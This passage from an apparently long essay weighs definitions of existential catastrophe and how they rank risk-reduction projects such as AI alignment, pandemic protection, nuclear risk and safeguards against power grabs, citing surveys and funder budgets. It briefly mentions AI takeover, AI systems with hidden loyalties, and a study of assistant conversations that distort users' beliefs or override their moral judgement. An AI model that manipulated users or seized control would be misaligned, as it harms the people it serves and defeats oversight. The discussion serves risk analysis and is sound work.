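How hard the best future is to reach also affects what counts as a catastrophe. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving future would on average be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we use exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. A society worth 5% of the best would then lose only 37.5% of that expected value, which meets neither of Greaves's thresholds. By her test, falling far short of the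 best future is not a catastrophe if we never had much chance of reaching it.

### Would a good society correct itself?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but engineers build them all the time because they set out to. A society that deliberately looked for its moral mistakes might find the best future in the same way.

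Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible course over time. If so, a modest loss of values would do little lasting harm, because later generations would repair it. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that people might discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out because they do not want to change. Earlier decisions might also prevent them from acting on what they had learned. But MacAskill and Assadi expect future people to understand the competitive forces acting on them, and think those people may be able to cooperate to resist these forces.

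A society could plausibly correct itself if its members have the time to reflect and the power to change course, but value erosion could remove both. The digital workers in Bostrom's example could not spare the time to reflect, and people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario might see the problem but no longer have any influence.

### Whose values set the standard?

Many moral changes that people now welcome would have looked like a loss of values to their ancestors. A devout European from 1600 might see falling church attendance, legal divorce and religious tolerance as signs that civilisation had collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

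MacAskill and Moorhouse note that slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments were normal for much of history, and that even the victims often did not see them as wrong. Protecting those societies' values from erosion would have prevented the abolition of slavery. Present values may contain equally serious mistakes. Many religious believers, environmentalists and socialists think the modern world is deeply flawed, though for different reasons.

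A change therefore isn't bad just because it departs from today's values or because nobody chose it. Nobody chose farming, but it eventually made modern medicine and science possible.

A better standard is whether people would endorse the change after learning the relevant facts, hearing the best arguments and having time to think. Abolition probably meets this standard, because many people who had accepted slavery turned against it once they learned how enslaved people lived. Bostrom's society without conscious minds almost certainly fails it, because it is hard to imagine an argument that would make people want such a society.

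People can approve of something at the time and reject it on reflection. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the AI assistant Claude that might distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Users rated these conversations more positively than usual. Yet some who had sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it and said the words did not sound like them.

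But reflection may not lead everyone to the same answer. Assadi thinks people might converge if most moral disagreements are about facts, or if there are moral truths that anyone can discover. Otherwise, people who start with different values may still disagree after unlimited thought. People whose values have already changed may also endorse the change because they judge it by their new values. If AI systems supply most of the arguments, they could also influence people's reflection.

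The loss of a value is less worrying when people abandon it after a free debate than when they abandon it because those who kept it went out of business. But the cause is only a clue to whether a change is bad, because competition has also led to changes that most people now endorse. For example, governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

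The objection from past moral change shows that people are likely to misjudge less extreme cases of value erosion, especially while living through them. It does not show that value erosion is impossible, and the extreme cases remain fairly clear.

### What would show that erosion is under way?

A loss of influence is easier to measure than a loss of values. If AI replaced human workers, the share of income that goes to wages should fall well below 60%. A fall in households' share of spending would be more worrying, because it would suggest that people were not making up for lost wages in other ways. But neither figure would show whether people's values had changed for the worse.

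*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a measure of disempowerment for one person who relies on an AI adviser. The measure compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they achieve by following the advice, judging both by their original goals. The paper leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes those goals, which a measure of value erosion would most need to include.

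Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations comes closer. They found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which was the most common severe problem. In conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe problems seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study also covers only single conversations with one company's assistant, so it is weak evidence about society as a whole.

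Studies that followed the same people for years would be more informative. Researchers could ask whether people still endorsed their new values after a period without AI advice. They could also look for practices that nearly everyone involved wanted to stop but could not stop alone without falling behind competitors. Such practices would be good evidence that competition was overriding people's values.

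### What critics say about gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that AI would take influence from everyone. People would lose their wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers, and could use AI to invest the income. Governments could tax anything AI systems earned. As long as people had most of the money, they would decide which culture was worth producing. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asked why voters would not elect politicians who promised an economy that met their needs.

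Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend on AI systems with the wrong aims or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes. If he is right, much of the danger remains, but it should be counted under AI takeover or dictatorship rather than again as a separate risk.

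His economic argument is strong against the claim that lost wages alone would disempower everyone, but it is weaker on culture, because what people want to buy depends partly on the culture around them. Property and taxes also depend on governments continuing to protect people's interests, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Countries also regulate AI differently, so a single worldwide decline is less likely than many different paths. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or universal, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since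 the textile workers did not stop mechanization and strikes lose much of their force when employers no longer need the strikers.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about cooperation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, people might still fail to solve problems that require cooperation. The author is unsure whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone becomes more capable. In an arms race, for example, better diplomats might find a settlement or cleverer ways to threaten one another.

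Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, and it may justify leaving some of the work until later. But the extra time helps only if people notice the change while they still have the power to reverse it and still want to.

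## Should priorities follow a definition of catastrophe at all?

Someone who accepts the potential-based definition could still spend money on preventing losses too small to count as existential catastrophes, but Bostrom advised against this. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Astronomical Waste*, he wrote that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

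Under Maxipok, a loss just large enough to count as an existential catastrophe gets full attention, while a slightly smaller one gets none. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026).

### The assumption behind Maxipok

Maxipok makes sense if almost every likely future is either very good or nearly worthless, because avoiding the worthless ones is then the only way to make a large difference. Bostrom accepted this condition, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures range smoothly from bad to good. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption Dichotomy. In their version, nothing people do can produce a future of middling value.

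One defence of Dichotomy is that any fairly good society would eventually correct its remaining mistakes, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. Another defence is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy people would be close to it, most futures in which civilisation survives would be about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that suffering seems to have no matching floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so even a tiny chance that someone fills them with suffering could outweigh everything good. On this view people should perhaps welcome extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok implies.

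Another defence is that the best uses of resources may be more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses. Any future without them would then be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But brightness, loudness and weight seem to increase only slightly when the physical stimulus doubles, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

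Even if the best uses are that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. If a third of all resources went to groups that used them in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out and most surviving futures would be about equally good. This argument holds only if the groups' values vary independently. If they all inherited the same institutions or AI systems, one early decision could shift the average.

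### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. They compare it with a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control:

- Pb is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline, and Px is the chance if they take action x.
- Kb is the expected value of the future under the baseline if no existential catastrophe happens, and Kx is the same value if they take action x.

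If a future after an existential catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value is PbKb under the baseline and PxKx with the action. The gain is therefore:

PxKx − PbKb

Subtracting PxKb and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but separates the two parts:

Gain = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving future better or worse. Someone following Maxipok considers only existential impact.

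Assigning every existential catastrophe a value of zero is a simplification. Under it, an action that made life after an AI takeover less terrible, without preventing the takeover, would have no value in either part.

### The world government case

MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. But it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

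If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 100 and Kx is 95:

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5
- Net change: −4

Maxipok recommends the world government even though it makes the future worse by 4% of the value of a surviving future. A rule based on extinction alone would recommend it too. The 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds, so it doesn't affect the decision.

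The result depends on how much extinction risk the world government removes and on the loss being permanent. The government would be worth having if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%. If the loss lasted only a thousand years out of a possible billion, it would reduce the future's value by about one part in 20 million, and the world government would clearly be the better choice.

MacAskill and Assadi therefore need to show that something other than an existential catastrophe can have permanent effects. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Besides AI systems that enforce fixed rules, they suggest the first division of space could last indefinitely because the distances between stars would make settled systems easy to defend. A short dictatorship could also become permanent if the dictator used ten years in power to secure another twenty and acquired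 advanced AI during that time.

If only the end of civilisation had permanent effects, the right rule would be to maximise the chance that civilisation survives in some form. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this rule would not favour AI safety work, since AI systems that replaced humans could continue civilisation.

They suggest that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", decisions that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The world government case easily qualifies. This threshold is far lower than Greaves's, but applying it still requires a standard for what makes a future valuable.

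### Is Maxipok wrong or only imperfect?

One reader in the online discussion objected that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, as Bostrom had written, so a single counterexample cannot refute it. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter rule: in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. The reader thought it would be fairer to test whether people who followed Maxipok would do better than those who followed some other simple rule.

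This is a good objection, but the world government case shows only that following Maxipok can lead to bad choices, not how often it does. MacAskill and Assadi also don't show that pursuing grand challenges would usually work better.

The same reader suggested that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. If so, they would themselves be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already cover them. The reader allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that used its half well and one that did not. MacAskill's own argument that the best futures are a narrow target gives this reply some support.

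Another reader thought governments could agree on Maxipok more easily. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This is a practical reason to focus on extreme losses even if smaller ones matter too.

Following a definition of catastrophe helps only if people know how to reduce existential risk. A reader of Forethought's short summary, *Against Maxipok*, doubted that they do, because some want to slow AI down while others want careful developers to press ahead before careless ones do. Attempts to improve a future in which humanity survives face the same uncertainty, and probably more of it, because people would also have to predict which institutions would turn out well.

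### Whose values are in the definition?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the definition itself. They argue that the most influential work on existential risk combines three views that few people hold:

- Transhumanism sees value in going beyond present human biology.
- Total utilitarianism tries to maximise total wellbeing, including by adding more happy people.
- Strong longtermism holds that the effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now.

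Under Bostrom's definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put that in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They also cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. CAPAS, a research centre at Heidelberg University, is also concerned that Bostrom's wording could classify any political movement that stood in the way of ever more advanced intelligence as an existential risk.

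Ord's definition looks more neutral because it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp (2024) reply that people cannot tell which dangers threaten their potential until they know what it is. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid certain outcomes, such as a nuclear winter, but expect much more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting.

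Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sets out three main positions on whether extinction caused by artificial superintelligence would be bad and why. The reason affects how extinction should rank against other risks. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone who agrees has little reason to rank a quick extinction far above a slow famine that kills nearly everyone.

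Cremer and Kemp recommend separating ethics from the study of risk. Some researchers would estimate the chance of extinction or of a given death toll, while others would ask how bad extinction is and what makes a society good. People with different values could then use the same probabilities.

Nobody can turn probabilities into priorities without some standard for comparing outcomes. Using the number of deaths or survivors as that standard is a moral choice. Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective.

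One commenter on Cremer and Kemp's work saw no problem in a small field attracting people with unusual values, since people with other values dominate nearly every other field. That is a fair defence of private research, but it is weaker when researchers advise governments on measures that affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Bostrom's argument for worldwide surveillance to prevent catastrophic attacks. An authoritarian government could take over such a system, so people who fear dictatorship more than terrorism might reject it.

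### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments can avoid much of this dispute by asking only how many present lives a measure would save and what it would cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that this test alone justifies far more spending than governments do now. They see two problems with asking governments to act for the sake of future generations. Many people do not think it would be a great loss if those generations never existed. And if it would be a great loss, governments should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would never accept.

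They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which would cost less than $400 billion and include vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points:

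1. If five of nine billion people died, an average American would have a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The programme therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. This is the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and it reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.
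4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, more than the programme's cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest number because it is a judgement, not a measurement. On these assumptions, the programme would still pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.062 points. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points more realistic.

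They also mix two definitions of catastrophe when they estimate the risk. They combine Ord's 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and get at least a 17% chance over a century that five billion people die. But Ord's 10% includes AI takeovers that leave most people alive. If only half of the AI catastrophes he counts killed five billion people, the total would be about 12.5%. The programme would then have to remove about 8% of the risk over the decade, instead of 5%, to achieve the same reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

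Definitions still affect the ranking under cost-benefit analysis. It ranks nuclear war higher than a policy focused on existential risk would. It gives little weight to refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild, though Shulman and Thornley would fund these if citizens were willing to pay for them. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually. A government could in principle also ask what citizens would pay to prevent a permanent dictatorship or value erosion, but people may find it hard to put a price on preventing either.

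### How much is a reduction in existential risk worth?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but thinks philosophers have greatly overestimated how many lives reducing existential risk would save.

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, by multiplying 10¹⁶ future lives by 10⁻⁸. But humanity would have to survive ten million more centuries to reach 10¹⁶ lives, and avoiding a catastrophe in this century does not prevent one in the next. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be about two in a million, roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

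The danger from other hazards and later centuries matters in a surprising way. Suppose the total risk is *r* in every century, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and an action reduces the risk in this century alone by *f*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* on average, so:

Gain = *f* × *v* / *r*

If existential risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point gains 5% of a century's value, compared with 50% if the risk is 2% per century. Eliminating all of this century's risk gains one century's value, however high the risk is. People who argue that the world is extremely dangerous may therefore be weakening the case for reducing existential risk.

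Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that a large biosecurity programme would save a year of life for $18–50. If the total risk is 20% a century and the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

The number of future people may also be far smaller than Bostrom assumed. Birth rates are falling, and Thorstad cites a projection in which they settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Nobody can reliably predict birth rates over many centuries, but there is no good reason to assume that the population will always be as large as the Earth could support.

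These corrections matter much less if existential risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there, as Ord hopes. Humanity could then expect an extremely long future if it survived this century. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this way. His models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't directly cover a permanent dictatorship.

Shulman and Thornley's argument is largely unaffected, because most of the benefit goes to people who are already alive.

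A shorter expected future also makes present deaths matter more in the ranking. Suppose humanity can expect five more centuries with ten billion people alive at a time, which comes to five trillion years of life. A nuclear war that killed five billion people with 40 years left each would take away 200 billion years of life. Ord's 5% chance of full-scale war then gives an expected loss of 10 billion years from deaths, and his 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war gives an expected loss of 5 billion. Two thirds of the expected harm from nuclear war would come from the deaths. If we instead expected Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the deaths would be a negligible share of the expected harm.

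The top of Ord's list stays the same even with such a short future. His 10% estimate for AI implies an expected loss of 500 billion years of life, and his 3.3% for engineered pandemics implies about 170 billion, compared with 15 billion for nuclear war. With the superforecasters' 2022 medians, and assuming that every mass-death catastrophe kills five billion people, the same method gives an expected loss from AI only about twice that from nuclear weapons.

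## Which projects keep their priority under every definition?

Donors and governments choose between projects, and one project can reduce several risks at once. A project can also matter a lot without preventing a disaster. Emergency food, for example, could greatly affect how many people survive a nuclear war.

The table rates eight kinds of project by how much success would matter under each definition. The ratings are rough judgements and leave out cost. Some of the names need explaining:

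- AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.
- Emergency foods are ones that people could produce without normal harvests, such as seaweed or food made in factories.
- Safeguards against power grabs include tests for secret loyalties in AI systems and rules about who can command them.
- Work on values and institutions includes deciding what rights digital minds should have and who should control resources in space.

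| Project | Extinction-only | Collapse-based | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | High: most forecasts make AI the likeliest cause | High: AI ranks first or second for mass death | High: it also prevents takeovers that spare people |
| Pandemic detection and protection | Medium: ordinary diseases leave survivors, but an engineered organism might not | High: natural and engineered pandemics could both kill on a huge scale | Medium: survivors would keep farms, machines and libraries, unless the organism persisted |
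| Nuclear risk reduction | Low: even a large war would probably leave survivors | High: famine could kill billions | Medium: it depends on whether survivors would rebuild |
| Emergency foods | Low: some people would find enough to eat anyway | High: hunger would cause most deaths after a nuclear war | Low to medium: a society that can feed itself is less likely to break down for good |
| Shelters | High, if a disaster kills everyone outside | Very low: they hold too few people to change the death toll | Medium: the occupants would also have to rebuild |
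| Climate mitigation | Low: some regions would stay habitable | Medium: failed harvests could lead to state failure and war | Low to medium: warming makes other disasters likelier and recovery harder |
| Safeguards against power grabs | Low: a dictator usually wants subjects | Low: a coup need not kill many people | High: they could prevent a permanent dictatorship |
| Work on values and institutions | Low: everyone may survive a bad future | Low: industry can thrive in a bad society | High if lock-in is near, otherwise low |

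### Projects that hold up throughout

AI alignment is the only project that rates high under every definition of catastrophe. It makes every kind of AI takeover less likely, so people can support it without agreeing on which outcome would be worst.

Alignment work would lose its priority if the definition of extinction counted AI as a survivor, because it would then prevent very few extinctions. Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate, defined extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. One participant put the chance of this happening this century at much less than 1%, because an AI that destroyed humanity would almost always survive.

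Pandemic protection is the next most robust priority. Shulman and Thornley point out that the case for it doesn't depend on preventing a global catastrophe. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic proposals to cost.

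The definition still affects which pandemic projects come first. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, lists four priorities in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026): protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and rapid development of medical treatments. Respirators would help against a previously unknown organism, which matters most if catastrophe means extinction. Someone who mainly expects another influenza pandemic might prefer to fund influenza vaccines.

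Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that only wanted to save people alive today would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. The best AI and pandemic projects are worth funding under either goal, and additional projects often achieve less because they partly duplicate earlier ones.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either project alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

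This is a good reason to expect agreement about the first few billion dollars, but a weaker one for later spending, when the cheap projects that everyone supports will already be funded.

### Saving lives and saving the species

Nuclear risk reduction falls from high to low priority when the definition of catastrophe changes from collapse to extinction. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government focused on existential risk would move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemic projects that save too few people alive today to justify their cost. They also see reasons to keep funding nuclear work, because a nuclear war would leave humanity more exposed to other catastrophes and could change the character of the societies that shape the future.

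Emergency foods matter mainly for the risk of collapse, but a strict threshold of 10% of humanity killed would miss much of their benefit. Xia and colleagues estimated that 5.3 billion people would have no food after the largest nuclear war they modeled. If emergency foods cut the number who starved to 2 billion, they would save 3.3 billion lives, but the war would still kill well over 10% of humanity and count as a catastrophe. Anyone comparing projects should therefore count deaths, and use the threshold only to decide which disasters to study.

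Shelters, by contrast, can reduce the risk of extinction while saving few lives on average. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would kill everyone outside a shelter for 10,000 people, and the shelter works half the time. The shelter reduces the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points but saves only five lives on average (0.05% × 10,000). A project that made the disaster half as likely would reduce the risk of extinction by the same amount and save four million lives on average.

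These two projects are equally good under the extinction-only definition, so a donor would choose the cheaper one. The shelter is worse under the potential-based definition because its occupants might never rebuild. If they had a 50% chance of rebuilding, the shelter would reduce existential risk by only 0.025 points.

The example assumes that nobody survives elsewhere. Distant islands and isolated communities already protect people against most disasters, so a shelter adds protection only when all of them fail. It could help against a stealthy pathogen, but probably not against a hostile AI that could find it. Mirror bacteria that stayed in the soil would be a harder case, since the occupants might never be able to leave. Shulman and Thornley give self-sustaining colonies, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else, as an example of something too costly for voters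 to accept.

Climate mitigation never rates high in the table, but most of the case for it is based on heat deaths, floods and lost income that none of the definitions includes. According to Shulman and Thornley, replacing fossil fuels is also too expensive to be worthwhile for any country acting alone, though it would be worthwhile for a group of countries acting together.

### Projects that matter mainly for potential

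Safeguards against power grabs and work on values prevent few deaths directly. Their importance depends on whether the future would go permanently wrong without them.

In the debate that Tremlett hosted, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested to William MacAskill that improvements in a society's values may fade unless lock-in preserves them. MacAskill thought lock-in was quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely.

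This gives safeguards an advantage over broader work on values. A rule that stops one person from controlling an army of AI systems only has to work during the years when someone could use such an army to seize permanent power, while a campaign to improve public values has to succeed and its effects have to last until lock-in.

Tyler John, another participant, suggested that attempts to change the long-term future are roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values. This description fits attempts to make one moral view permanent much better than it fits attempts to keep many groups able to disagree.

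### Where should $100 million go?

Suppose a donor could spend $100 million on any one project and remove 1% of the risk that project addresses. Each dollar would then remove one ten-billionth of that risk.

The table uses the superforecasters' 2022 medians for extinction and mass death. For lost potential, it uses their implied 1.5% chance of an AI takeover, and a nuclear figure of 0.47% that assumes a 10% chance of no recovery. The 0.3% for permanent dictatorship comes from the invented numbers in the earlier example of an AI-enabled coup. Each cell shows the risk, followed by how much the $100 million reduces it, in chances per million.

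| Project | Extinction-only | Collapse-based | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk reduction | 0.074%, cut by 7 | 4%, cut by **400** | 0.47%, cut by 47 |
| AI alignment | 0.38%, cut by **38** | 2.13%, cut by 213 | 1.5%, cut by **150** |
| Safeguards against power grabs | About 0 | About 0 | 0.3%, cut by 30 |

A donor who wants to prevent mass death would do better to fund nuclear work, which achieves almost twice as much as alignment towards that goal. Alignment is the better choice for preventing extinction, where it achieves about five times as much as nuclear work, and for preventing lost potential, where it achieves three times as much.

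The assumption that $100 million removes 1% of each risk is the weakest part of the example. Under the mass-death definition, alignment would match nuclear work if the money removed 1.9% of AI risk instead of 1%. Under the extinction definition, nuclear work would match alignment if it removed 5.1% of nuclear risk. Under the lost-potential definition, safeguards against permanent dictatorship would match alignment if they removed 5% of that risk. Nobody can measure these percentages well enough to rule out differences of that size.

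### When neglect outweighs the definition

The first dollars spent on a problem usually achieve more than later ones, because people fund the best opportunities first. A simple version of this idea is:

Gain from the next dollar ≈ *k* × *R* / *S*

*R* is the risk under the chosen definition, *S* is total current spending to reduce it, and *k* is the problem's tractability, meaning how easily money reduces the risk. If two problems are equally tractable and one already receives ten times as much money, its risk has to be ten times as high for it to have the same priority for the next dollar.

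By the superforecasters' estimates, changing the definition from mass death to extinction raises AI's importance relative to nuclear war almost tenfold. A tenfold difference in spending or tractability in favor of work on nuclear war would cancel that increase.

Costs vary at least that much. Shulman and Thornley propose nuclear measures such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems and taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and they doubt that their proposals would cost more than $10 billion over a decade. A system to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens would cost about $18 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run. The nuclear measures could be better value even for someone who thinks pandemics are the greater danger, though experts disagree about how well those measures would work.

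MacAskill thinks work on improving the future is more neglected than work on preventing extinction, and that this is a reason to favour it. Most people want to stay alive, so he expects governments to spend more on preventing deadly catastrophes as the danger becomes obvious. Hardly anyone is interested in how people will use resources outside the solar system, and he doubts that this will change much.

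He accepts that such work may be hard, but notes that preventing AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, when there were almost no organisations to fund. Coefficient Giving, for example, says it gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and the programme now runs several groups a year, each with about 100. This shows that an obscure field can become fundable, but people remember early grants that succeeded better than those that failed.

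### How forecasters would divide the money

The 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants about money as well as probabilities. According to Hadshar, they answered three questions, once before the tournament and once after it:

- How would they divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk?
- How would they divide the time of 100 new researchers?
- How would they divide $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, if nobody were spending anything on it yet?

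Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, with one exception. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and put AI second.

Hadshar suggests they thought AI should receive less money than nuclear risk overall but was more underfunded at the time. The formula above supports this reading, because existing spending affects the value of an extra $10,000 but not how to divide a budget that starts from nothing.

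The wording may also have mattered. The question about extra money mentioned existential risk, while the $50 billion question mentioned catastrophic risk, and the superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear war differently for the two kinds of risk. But the wording cannot be the whole explanation, because they had put AI first on the same $50 billion question before the tournament.

### What AI safety leaders wanted in 2026

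In the survey, attendees of the February 2026 summit on existential risk rated whether their community should spend more or less on each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

Work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Work on making the future better averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, so respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on it.

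Respondents were scoring changes to current spending, which already favoured misaligned AI, so a low score does not mean that they considered it a small danger. Those who gave at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected human-level AI later leaned clearly towards spending less. One respondent wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably handle it, but thought the same agencies were a more likely source of authoritarian danger.

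Respondents also chose up to three kinds of work they thought deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen.

A critic in the online discussion objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and that widely read memos had promoted work on human takeover beforehand. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, while others voted for growth in every area. The result is good evidence of opinion within one influential group, but it does little to show where money would do most good.

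### What Coefficient Giving funds

Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause "severe or even irreversible harm to humans on a global scale", and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. This wording is closest to the collapse-based definition, under which nuclear war ranks near the top. But the funder concentrates on AI and biology, which better fits a ranking by extinction or lost potential. Coefficient Giving says its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals refers to existential risk and focuses on engineered threats.

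Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these commitments:

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its two main reasons for the increase are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and that other donors may soon bring large amounts of money that organisations must be ready to use. Neither reason involves a new definition of catastrophe, so beliefs about timing seem to have changed this funder's budget more than any change in definition.

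How neglected a risk is depends on what everyone spends on it. Coefficient Giving spends about six times as much on AI as on biosecurity, while Ord's risk estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics. Those figures alone might favor giving the next dollar to biosecurity, but they leave out government spending. Shulman and Thornley report that the US government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, although much of it did little against the most extreme threats. They put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, but a single funder now spends far more than that.

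### What governments count

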